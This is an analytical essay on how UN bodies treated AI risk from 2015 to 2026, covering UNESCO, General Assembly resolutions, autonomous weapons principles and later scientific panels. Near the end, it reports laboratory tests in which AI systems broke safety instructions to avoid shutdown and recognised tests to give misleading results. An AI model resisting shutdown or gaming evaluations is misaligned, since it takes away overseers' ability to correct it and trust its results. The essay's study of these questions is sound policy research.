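The draft resolution sent to the General Conference recognises "risks and challenges" from AI, especially worsening inequality and effects on human rights. A clause about promoting AI with human values in education, science, culture and communication refers to the benefit of present and future generations. Bostrom could have used that phrase in his case for reducing existential risk, but neither the draft nor the summary of the Board's debate mentions superintelligence or human extinction.

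Member states voted for the recommendation on 26 November 2019, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. This was 15 months after Azoulay's request to COMEST, which is fast for the UN. A special group of experts then prepared a draft for governments to consider in 2021.

UNESCO's member states adopted the final text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 23 November 2021. It addresses the long term in a sentence about how AI could "challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency", a concern about dignity and autonomy rather than survival. It also calls for humans to make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, and states that the choice to cede control to AI in limited contexts "remains that of humans". These rules could apply to a superintelligence,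 but only if people could still enforce them.

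## AI risk in policy texts from UN headquarters, 2017–2019

While COMEST worked on robots and AI in Paris, five texts on new technology, dated December 2017 to June 2019, came out of UN headquarters, written by governments, officials and invited experts. They deal mostly with jobs, inequality, access to technology and weapons. The idea that people must keep control over machines entered UN policy in these years, but as a rule about the use of force.

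### The vocabulary of long-term risk

UN General Assembly resolution 72/242 (2017) is about how rapid technological change will affect the Sustainable Development Goals. *Securing Our Common Future* (2018) is Secretary-General António Guterres's agenda for disarmament. The *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018) sets out how UN staff should approach AI, biotechnology, robotics and similar fields. None of the three texts mentions superintelligence or AGI.

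| | Resolution 72/242 | Disarmament agenda | Strategy on New Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 December 2017 | 24 May 2018 | September 2018 |
| "Superintelligence" | No | No | No |
| "General intelligence" | No | No | No |
| "Existential" | No | Twice, about nuclear weapons | No |
| "Catastrophic" | No | Once, about nuclear weapons | No |
| Human control over machines | No | Yes, over weapons | No |
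| Dangers from new technology | Disrupted labour markets, a digital divide between and within countries | Autonomous weapons, armed drones, cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons | Unemployment, inequality, bias, hate speech, surveillance, cyberattacks |

UN officials were willing to use the word "existential" for nuclear weapons, as they did in the disarmament agenda. They had evidence of the danger that any delegate would accept. Two bombs had killed an estimated 300,000 people, and about 15,000 weapons remained in stockpiles. Superintelligence had never harmed anyone, so the case for worrying about it rested only on arguments.

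The missing words are weaker evidence for the resolution because it is short, is about development, and mentions only automation, not AI. Their absence from the strategy is stronger evidence because AI is one of its main subjects.

### Mexico's resolution

Mexico was the resolution's main proponent. In 2017 its diplomats formed a group of states interested in "exponential technological change", which had grown to 34 members by December 2018, according to a *UN Chronicle* article on Mexico's initiative (2018). Participants in a UN expert meeting also wanted regular UN discussions of the subject, whose effects they considered as challenging and complex as those of environmental change. The General Assembly's record of the draft (2017) lists 20 sponsors, including Georgia, whose mission had hosted Bostrom and Tegmark in 2015.

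The Assembly adopted the text by consensus. Mexico's ambassador, Juan José Gómez Camacho, said the UN usually reacted to challenges instead of anticipating them, because its thinking was too rigid. He also assured the meeting that the aim was to understand the effects of technology and deal with them, not to limit or regulate it (United Nations, *75th Plenary Meeting of General Assembly 72nd Session*).

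Some states had reservations even about that. Japan pointed out that another committee already had two items on technology, and that states had agreed to hold the discussion inside an existing forum to avoid duplication. The United States said the subject did not deserve a separate track in the Assembly. It also distanced itself from wording on "access to technology", in case this promoted transfers of intellectual property without the owners' consent.

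The remaining text was a request for existing UN bodies on science and technology to consider, within their current mandates and resources, how rapid technological change would affect the 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The first findings were due at a forum in June 2018.

Part of the resolution could have covered the control problem. Digital Watch's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2017) quotes the Assembly as noting that the effects of such change "are not fully understood", and the full sentence includes cases where the pace is especially fast. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be the most extreme case. But the Assembly asked for effects on the development goals, which have targets for hunger, schooling and clean water and none for keeping control of machines.

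Mexico's concern was mostly about work. The *UN Chronicle* article cites a World Bank estimate that machines could technically take over two thirds of jobs in developing countries in the coming decades. The adjusted share ranges from 55 percent in Uzbekistan to 85 percent in Ethiopia. The article notes that low wages and slow adoption would reduce the effect, but the figures still explain why governments of poorer countries wanted to discuss technology. The article's "good news" is that rapid change is in its early stages and "is still under our control". "Control" here means that governments can still choose good policies, not that machines will do what people want.

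The Assembly's series of resolutions first mentioned AI specifically a year later, in Resolution 73/17, which Mexico also presented. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 November 2018 and invited its president to hold a high-level debate on rapid technological change in the session that began in September 2019. UNCTAD's *The impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development* (2019), the Secretary-General's report in response to the first resolution, again focused on what new technology would mean for the 2030 goals.

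### An internal strategy for UN staff

Guterres's strategy came from inside the UN, and governments did not negotiate the text. It grew out of two meetings in late 2017, one of a committee on UN programmes and one of the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN agencies meet under the Secretary-General. His office consulted the agencies, and a small "New Technology Reference Group" helped design the strategy. It was published in September 2018, but work had started well before then, since the disarmament agenda already referred to it in May.

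The strategy lists four commitments: to train UN staff, to speak publicly about benefits and risks, to support discussions about rules, and to help governments build their own expertise. It included plans for closer analysis in 2018 of two areas that technology might disrupt, employment and food security. Guterres also told staff that engaging with new technologies was part of carrying out their existing tasks and "not a new mandate".

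That instruction reassured governments that the UN was not expanding its powers. It allowed a labour specialist to study automation and a human rights officer to study surveillance, but nobody's mandate covered the control problem.

Two passages nevertheless come close to the subject. In the first, Guterres asks how the UN can make sure people have a voice when a technology may affect them greatly, even if it comes from the other side of the world and its "effects and consequences are not yet evident". In the second, he promises to consult on whether the UN could provide a platform for emerging technologies that might threaten international peace and security but are "not covered by existing instruments or processes".

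Superintelligence fitted the second description better than autonomous weapons did, because a forum in Geneva already covered those weapons. An official who wanted to put the control problem on the agenda could have quoted this promise, but no consultation of that kind is known. The strategy's examples of technology in UN work are a drone test corridor in Malawi and an app that connects farmers with buyers in Zambia.

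### What became of the advisory committee on AI

IP-Watch's *Summit* reports that Houlin Zhao expected the 2017 summit to provide valuable input for a special advisory committee on AI, which Zhao said Guterres had proposed. Such a committee might have been a natural place to hear from Bostrom or Russell again.

No committee on AI appeared in the next two years. The 2018 strategy describes an innovation lab, the reference group and a possible "Technology Envoy", but no such committee. Instead, Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation on 12 July 2018, which IISD (2019) describes as an effort to strengthen cooperation between states and other groups and to contribute to public debate on a safe and inclusive digital future.

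The proposal may have become the panel. Both were meant to advise the Secretary-General on new technology, and according to the Global Observatory, a policy website, he made the subject a core priority in a speech in January 2018, after Zhao's remark and before the panel's creation. But no published document connects the two, and Zhao may have been describing an early idea that Guterres later dropped. If the panel did replace the committee, the subject widened from AI to digital technology in general, including internet access, online payments, data and cybersecurity. Guterres did not create an advisory body specifically on AI until October 2023.

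The panel's 20 members came from government, business and civil society, and its chairs were the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the online retailer Alibaba. The United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations* calls the panel an independent expert group. The panel's report was therefore advice to Guterres and did not bind him or any state. The panel met in person in September 2018 and January 2019 and delivered the report on 10 June.

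The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) covers the digital economy, work, human rights, trust, security and possible institutions for cooperation. Its main practical proposal is a "global commitment for digital cooperation" by 2020. The panel's members write that humanity is only "in the foothills" of the digital age. UN News's *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* lists the risks in the accompanying declaration as exploitation by private companies, a failure to realise human potential and the stifling of necessary regulation.

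The panel went further than the disarmament agenda by covering civilian systems, such as hospital software, as well as military drones. It recommended that people should be accountable for autonomous systems and able to get explanations of their decisions, and that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. But this last rule only limits what people delegate. It does not address the machine in Bostrom's examples, which might be given a harmless task, such as making paperclips, and then make life-and-death decisions that nobody had delegated to it.

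### A plan for AI in developing countries

In May 2019, the UN Chief Executives Board endorsed the UN system's strategy for AI, *A United Nations System-wide Strategic Approach and Road Map for Supporting Capacity Development on Artificial Intelligence* (CEB/2019/1/Add.3). ITU led the drafting with other agencies. The plan was meant for UN agencies that help governments use AI and make policy on it.

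"Capacity development" means giving countries the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. The plan focuses especially on the poorest billion people, and its main concern is that they will be left behind because their countries do not have enough networks, data or trained specialists. It also covers ethics, human rights and the effect on employment.

Building AI capacity can also help with safety, because a country with no AI specialists cannot judge whether a company's assurances about an advanced system are believable. But a plan to spread the use of AI will bring this benefit only if it also trains people to evaluate the dangers.

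### "Keeping humans in control"

Guterres launched the disarmament agenda in a speech at the University of Geneva on 24 May 2018. One of its chapters has a section on human control. Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda* describes the agenda's three priorities: eliminating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, reducing the harm from conventional ones, and dealing with new military technologies for the sake of future generations.

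The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs published the agenda, and Guterres thanked states, independent experts and civil society for contributing. The agenda is a self-described "non-paper", the diplomatic term for an informal text that people can discuss without committing to it. In the foreword, Guterres wrote that he did not mean to impose specific measures on member states.

The agenda's section "Keeping humans in control of weapons and artificial intelligence" is almost entirely about lethal autonomous weapons, although its title sounds very close to the control problem. Automation in war is old, and the agenda cites the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War and landmines as examples. People can reliably predict how those weapons will act, whereas autonomous weapons "may perform unanticipated or unexplainable actions". The only passage on AI outside weapons calls for considering its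 effects in "other military systems".

The agenda notes that by 2018 machine learning had surpassed people in narrow areas such as board games and pattern recognition, but that machines were still far from making the judgments the laws of war require. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and decide whether an attack would cause too much civilian harm for its military value. The danger in this argument is that machines are not capable enough to make these judgments, whereas Bostrom is concerned with machines that are too capable. Making such a machine better at recognising civilians would not help if it had no reason to spare them.

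Guterres promised to support states in drawing up new measures, "including though [sic] political or legally binding arrangements", so that humans always remain in control of the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* quotes the words "legally binding arrangements" but omits the political alternative, as does the account of the launch by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. A political declaration is much easier to get than a legally binding agreement, and a state that ignores it faces much milder consequences.

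### The weapons talks and their 11 principles

The forum for negotiating such measures was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members had discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. The first three annual meetings were informal. At the end of 2016 the members created a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired it for its first two years.

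The group decides by consensus, so a single objecting government can stop an agreement. By August 2018, 26 states had endorsed the campaign for a ban, according to UNA-UK (2018). Others, including the United States and Russia, thought existing law was enough. Governments also disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon, which made it hard to say what a ban would cover.

They could agree on general principles. The group drew up ten in August 2018 and added one on the interaction between humans and machines in 2019. The treaty's members endorsed all 11 that November. In shortened form, they are:

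1. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons.
2. Humans must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
3. The way humans and machines interact should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful.
4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
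5. States must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
6. States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation.
7. Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider whether the technology can help them to obey the law.
9. Policymakers should not treat these technologies as if they were human.
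10. Policy measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies, or access to them.
11. The Convention is an appropriate place to deal with the issue, since it balances military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

The principles are not binding, and they call for a "responsible chain of human command and control" rather than the stronger "meaningful human control" that campaigners wanted. An officer who sends out a weapon in the morning and lets it choose targets all day could claim to satisfy this wording. Even so, the principles carry more political weight than anything a UN body had previously written about advanced AI, because governments with opposing interests accepted the full text.

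The seventh principle is the closest to Bostrom's demand that safety work start before superintelligence exists. The ninth is also good advice for thinking about superintelligence. But both principles apply only to weapons, and the tenth protects civilian technology from the group's decisions. That was fair to countries that feared losing access to useful AI. But companies and universities were doing much of the work on more capable AI for civilian purposes, so the only UN forum with agreed language on human control had also agreed not to hinder that work.

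### What the weapons have in common with the control problem

With both armed drones and superintelligence, people rely on a machine whose actions they may be unable to foresee, and supervision can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. Suppose one operator supervises 50 armed drones, and each asks for permission to attack every ten seconds. The operator gets five requests a second, too many to examine, but an observer would still see a human approving each attack. With a superintelligence, approval could be just as meaningless for a single request, because the operator might not be able to foresee what the machine would do.

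Competition makes both problems worse. An army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not, and a laboratory that spends a year on safety may lose its lead. Wendell Wallach had already linked the two at the 2017 summit.

However, the incentives for autonomous weapons and superintelligence differ. A state that deploys a working autonomous weapon gains an advantage while other people suffer most of the harm, and diplomats exist to negotiate such conflicts of interest. Nobody gains from building a superintelligence that escapes control, including the builder. Rival governments might therefore find it easier to cooperate on the control problem, at least on sharing methods that keep a machine obedient, if they believed in the danger. In 2019 few of them had any reason to believe in it, because the subject was rarely on their agenda.

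Engineers already know how to build a drone that cannot fire until a soldier presses a button, so governments mainly have to agree to require that design. Agreement would not have been enough for a superintelligence, because no one yet knew how to keep one under human control.

Most failures of autonomous weapons would leave people able to learn from them. A drone attack on a wedding would be a terrible crime or accident, but investigators could examine the wreckage and a government could withdraw the model. The exception is a system that could start a nuclear war. The disarmament agenda warns about cyberattacks on nuclear command and early-warning networks but does not discuss giving AI a role in those networks. Such a discussion would have connected the agenda's two uses of "existential" with its section on human control.

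### The case for starting with present harms

The simplest defence of the texts is that they described real harms. Daño wrote in *Can the Technology Facilitation Mechanism help deliver the SDGs*, written for a civil-society report, that automation and robotics were already displacing jobs. Biased software and illegal surveillance had identifiable victims, and governments could help them with existing laws and budgets.

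A stronger defence of the Secretariat is that putting superintelligence first would have meant following a few philosophers and scientists at rich universities instead of its members. Developing countries make up most of the General Assembly, and they wanted jobs, access to technology and a smaller digital divide. Twenty countries spoke at an Assembly meeting on technology on 18 October 2018, and IISD's *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance* reports that states wanted more cooperation to improve livelihoods and to deal with security and development challenges.

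But poorer countries also have an interest in the long-term risk. Guterres noted in the strategy that new technologies were developing mostly in a few countries and organisations. If one of these lost control of a superintelligence, people in Malawi and Zambia would suffer the consequences without having had a say in the project. The UN is one of the few places where their governments could ask what safety measures the builders were taking. It would have been reasonable to tell these governments about the risk and let them decide how much it mattered.

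Expert disagreement was another reason for caution. Bengio and Schmidhuber had given the 2017 summit very different views on how near human-level AI was, and a UN official had no good way to decide between them. This is a strong argument against a treaty, which would have had to define something nobody had built, but a much weaker one against a study. The Assembly had asked for a study on rapid technological change because the effects were not well understood, and a chapter setting out both sides would have committed no government to either.

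Mexico also had a tactical reason to leave the subject out. The United States had reservations even about a resolution that only asked for research and did not mention AI. If Mexico had added a paragraph on human extinction, it might have lost the consensus, and with it a place for technology on the Assembly's agenda. No published record shows that Mexico considered adding one.

### Why preparation might have to come first

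The main objection is that UN rules often follow a disaster by decades. The disarmament agenda traces the taboo against chemical weapons to the horrors of the First World War, but states didn't conclude the convention banning them until 1992, more than 70 years after that war ended. Making rules after the disaster is bad enough for chemical weapons, but it cannot work for an existential catastrophe because nobody would be left to write them.

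The weapons talks show how long even a modest result takes. Governments needed five and a half years, from May 2014 to November 2019, to agree on 11 nonbinding principles about machines whose basic technology already existed. At the end of 2019, the median date for human-level AI in Müller and Bostrom's survey was about 20 years away. That leaves little time to spare once governments have taken an interest, agreed on terms and negotiated. The survey could also easily be wrong in either direction.

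The agenda praises the early ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in outer space, which governments agreed to in 1967, before any such weapons were in orbit. It describes arms control as a way to keep ahead of the dangers that science creates. It also cites Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 appeal to humanity to prevent nuclear war, calling their words "startlingly prescient" at the dawn of the age of AI.

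The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in space is only a partial precedent, because governments then knew what a nuclear weapon was and how to tell whether a country had one. A ban on superintelligence in 2019 would have lacked both a definition and a method of inspection. A premature treaty could also have done harm by regulating the wrong feature, such as the size of a computer or whether it had a robot body, and leading governments to believe they had dealt with the problem.

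A stronger, more modest version of the objection is that UN staff could have followed the technical research, asked experts each year what had changed, and worked out in advance which forum would handle a warning sign. The strategy's promise to consult on threats outside existing processes already gave them a reason to do this. It would have cost a few salaries, and work on jobs and autonomous weapons could have continued unchanged.

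## Whether the early contacts shaped later UN positions on catastrophic AI risk

In July 2023 António Guterres warned the Security Council of "catastrophic and existential risks" from AI. Three years later, a scientific panel created by the General Assembly reported that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Both statements are much closer to Bostrom's 2015 warning than the UN texts of 2017–2019 were. The early contacts contributed to some of the institutions behind these statements, but there is little evidence that the concern about catastrophe came from them. ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023 are a better explanation for it.

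### How to test for influence

An early meeting might show up in later UN work as a citation, a person who took part in both, or a shared phrase or argument. UN speeches rarely cite side events, so influence would usually leave no citation. If it left one in a given text only one time in ten, a reader who started at even odds and found no citation would lower the probability of influence only to about 47 percent. After four such texts, it would be about 40 percent, if the texts are independent. An author crediting a different source would be stronger evidence against influence.

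The timing of UN concern about catastrophe is better evidence of whether the early contacts mattered than continuity of staff or similar phrasing, because people change their minds and similar phrases may simply be common ones. Concern should have grown gradually after 2015 if the early contacts were the main cause, or risen suddenly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 if the chatbot was.

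### Whom the UN credited with the warning

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, at Britain's initiative. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) attributed the warning about existential risks to the "creators" of generative AI. He recalled telling the General Assembly in 2017 that AI would affect development, work and "the social fabric", but did not claim to have raised existential risks then.

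Guterres listed the 2018–2019 principles on autonomous weapons, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, UNICRI's advice on terrorist use of AI, and the AI for Good summits as starting points for governing AI, but he did not connect any of them with existential risk. According to the official record, UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Japan's minister also mentioned UNICRI, because Japan had hosted a side event with it the month before on terrorist misuse of AI. UNICRI was therefore still known for the subject it had emphasised in its account of the 2015 briefing.

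The AI for Good summit had met in Geneva less than two weeks before the Council met. In a short message to the summit, Guterres said that "even tech leaders and experts" were warning about AI, but his examples were autonomous weapons and disinformation (*Secretary-General's video message to the AI for Good Global Summit*, 2023). He asked the summit to keep looking for practical uses of AI that advance the Sustainable Development Goals. He did not mention existential risk, though this would have been a natural place to do so if the summits had been the source of his concern about it.

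The clearest citation is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body on AI that Guterres had set up. The body's members had consulted people who feared "darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote to this sentence cites the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023, little more than a year before the report. The statement is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

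The members wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and they did not endorse the fear of extinction. They said they would focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact". But they accepted that AI might one day need an international institution with powers of verification and enforcement.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has the longest list of sources, but none of its 386 references is to UNICRI or the 2015 briefing. In its discussion of propaganda, the panel cites a 2026 article, co-written by Bostrom, about how swarms of AI agents could threaten democracy.

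The panel does cite one 2015 paper on the control problem, *Corrigibility*, to support its statement that methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are underdeveloped. A "corrigible" machine is one that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares wrote the paper with three colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The idea reached the panel through a research paper that any computer scientist could have found without a UN meeting. An 11-year-old paper is weak support for a claim about the methods available in 2026, but the citation shows that the panel knew this line of research.

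### Where the new institutions came from

The early UN work more plausibly influenced the UN's later AI institutions. Guterres first proposed the advisory body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which responded to the 2019 report of the panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The advisory body then recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly established them in 2025 with resolution 79/325.

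The origin of the Gates and Ma panel is less clear. It may have grown out of the advisory committee on AI that Houlin Zhao mentioned at the first AI for Good summit. But the United Arab Emirates told the UN Security Council in 2023 that it and Switzerland had proposed the panel to Guterres five years earlier. The Emirates had an interest in taking credit, but its account still makes it less likely that the summit was the main source of the idea.

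The advisory body also first met three years after it was proposed, in October 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, a video message for the launch of the body's report, Guterres said he had launched the body "as generative artificial intelligence exploded in popularity". The UN already had a plan for such a body, but ChatGPT probably determined when the UN acted on it.

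The new scientific panel is much freer to examine Bostrom's problem than the weapons negotiators of 2014–2019 were. By 2019 governments had agreed on language about human control only for weapons, and had promised not to hamper civilian AI. Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to "the non-military domain", so its 40 members can study how people might lose control of a company's AI agent but not of an armed drone.

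The AI for Good summits still had a role, as the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place alongside the 2026 summit in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July. ITU could offer an established event with a large international audience, much as the CBRN meeting had given Bostrom an audience in 2015. This made the summit a convenient partner, but it does not show that the summit had persuaded anyone of the danger.

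### The people who came back

Several people connect the two periods.

| Person | 2015–2019 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres | Secretary-General; worried about jobs, inequality and autonomous weapons | Secretary-General; warned of existential risks |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Chaired the weapons talks and ran the secretariat of the digital cooperation panel | UN technology envoy; coordinated the scientific panel's secretariat |
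| Yoshua Bengio | Told the 2017 summit that human-level AI was very far away | Co-chaired the scientific panel; warned of catastrophic harm |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and of CSER in Cambridge | Member of the advisory body |

Gill is the strongest institutional link, but his main concerns do not seem to have changed. In 2018 he wanted India to use AI as a tool for solving problems. In the press release for the panel's report (United Nations, 2026), he spoke about displaced workers, inequality and countries that depend on other people's systems. Both statements are about who benefits from the technology.

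At the 2017 summit, Bengio opposed slowing research, even though he heard speakers who were much more worried about the future than he was. He has said that ChatGPT later changed his mind. So although he attended both the summit and the later event, his case is evidence that advances in AI, rather than the early contacts, shaped later positions.

Tallinn is the closest link to the people behind the early warnings. Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute when he spoke in New York, and CSER helped lead the trust team at the 2018 summit. Tallinn may have pushed for the advisory body's mention of extinction, but no published record shows who did. He was also one of 39 members, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. By the time he was chosen, the public warnings had made his subject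 much more prominent.

UNICRI, the institute that introduced the UN to superintelligence, had no visible part in the UN's most detailed report on losing control of AI. The report's list of staff in the scientific panel's secretariat does not include UNICRI. ITU provided two of the rapporteurs and UNESCO provided three.

### Similar words and similar arguments

The UN's coverage of the 2023 Council meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the "duality of risk and reward" in AI, which is very close to UNICRI's "risk-benefit duality". A press officer could easily have written the phrase without having heard of UNICRI, because speeches about new technologies usually mention both risks and benefits. At the same meeting, China's ambassador called AI a "double-edged sword".

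Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of two experts invited to the Council meeting, made an argument much closer to Bostrom's. He said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He told the Council that people had "not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind" and that finding a solution might take decades. His remarks put superintelligence in the official record of the UN's most powerful body, although Yi, like Bostrom, spoke only as a guest. The other expert, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, discussed misuse and unpredictable behaviour but not extinction.

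Mozambique responded by proposing that governments negotiate a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Many states could accept this cautious position, but it conflicts with Bostrom's reason for starting early, since clear evidence might arrive only when the machine was already too powerful.

The scientific panel calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Tegmark's argument about technologies that leave no room for a first mistake is similar. The panel, however, cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

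The panel also had evidence that nobody had in 2015. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some could recognise that they were being tested and produce misleading results. Russell and Bostrom had predicted both kinds of behaviour from general reasoning about goals. The panel could have reached its conclusion from these experiments alone, without any earlier contact between UN officials and either man.

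The panel's best-known warning came from Bengio, who said in a United Nations press release of 1 July 2026 that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of people with bad intentions. His statement is about the limits of knowledge as much as about AI. In a timeline accompanying its account of the Geneva dialogue, the United Nations instead says that the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" in June 2026. The June date may come from an informal General Assembly briefing on the panel, which an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) dates to 19 June.

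The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the UN, so even this is not strictly a UN position. Guterres had accepted in his own name in 2023 that AI posed a long-term global risk. When he presented the panel's report, he told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

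### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

The timing strongly favours the view that ChatGPT's release, rather than the early contacts, shaped the UN's later positions. UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation a year before the release, and it deals with human dignity and autonomy, not survival. Within eight months of the release, Guterres was speaking of existential risk in the Security Council. He told its members that he had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI, and noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months.

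In those eight months the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. The Statement on AI Risk followed in May, with signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even diplomats who were unable to judge a philosopher's argument could understand that companies were warning about their own products. Britain had also announced its safety summit, which it promoted at the Council meeting.

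The two explanations overlap because they involve some of the same people. Tegmark's institute organised the letter, and both he and Russell signed the statement in May. They and Bostrom had spent years making the control problem a respectable subject among AI researchers. Their ideas very probably influenced the UN, but mainly by persuading scientists and company leaders whom Guterres later quoted.

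The meetings themselves are harder to credit. Guterres's speech to the Council would probably have been much the same without the 2015 briefing, because ChatGPT, the researchers' warnings and Britain's invitation to speak did not depend on it. The briefings and summits of 2015–2019 had produced no comparable statement from him before ChatGPT was released.

The early meetings may still have had a small effect by making the idea of catastrophic AI risk more familiar. Some of the 130 people at the October 2015 event may have taken the warnings of 2023 more seriously because they had heard the argument before. But diplomats usually change posts every few years, so most of that audience had probably left New York long before the Security Council took up the subject.
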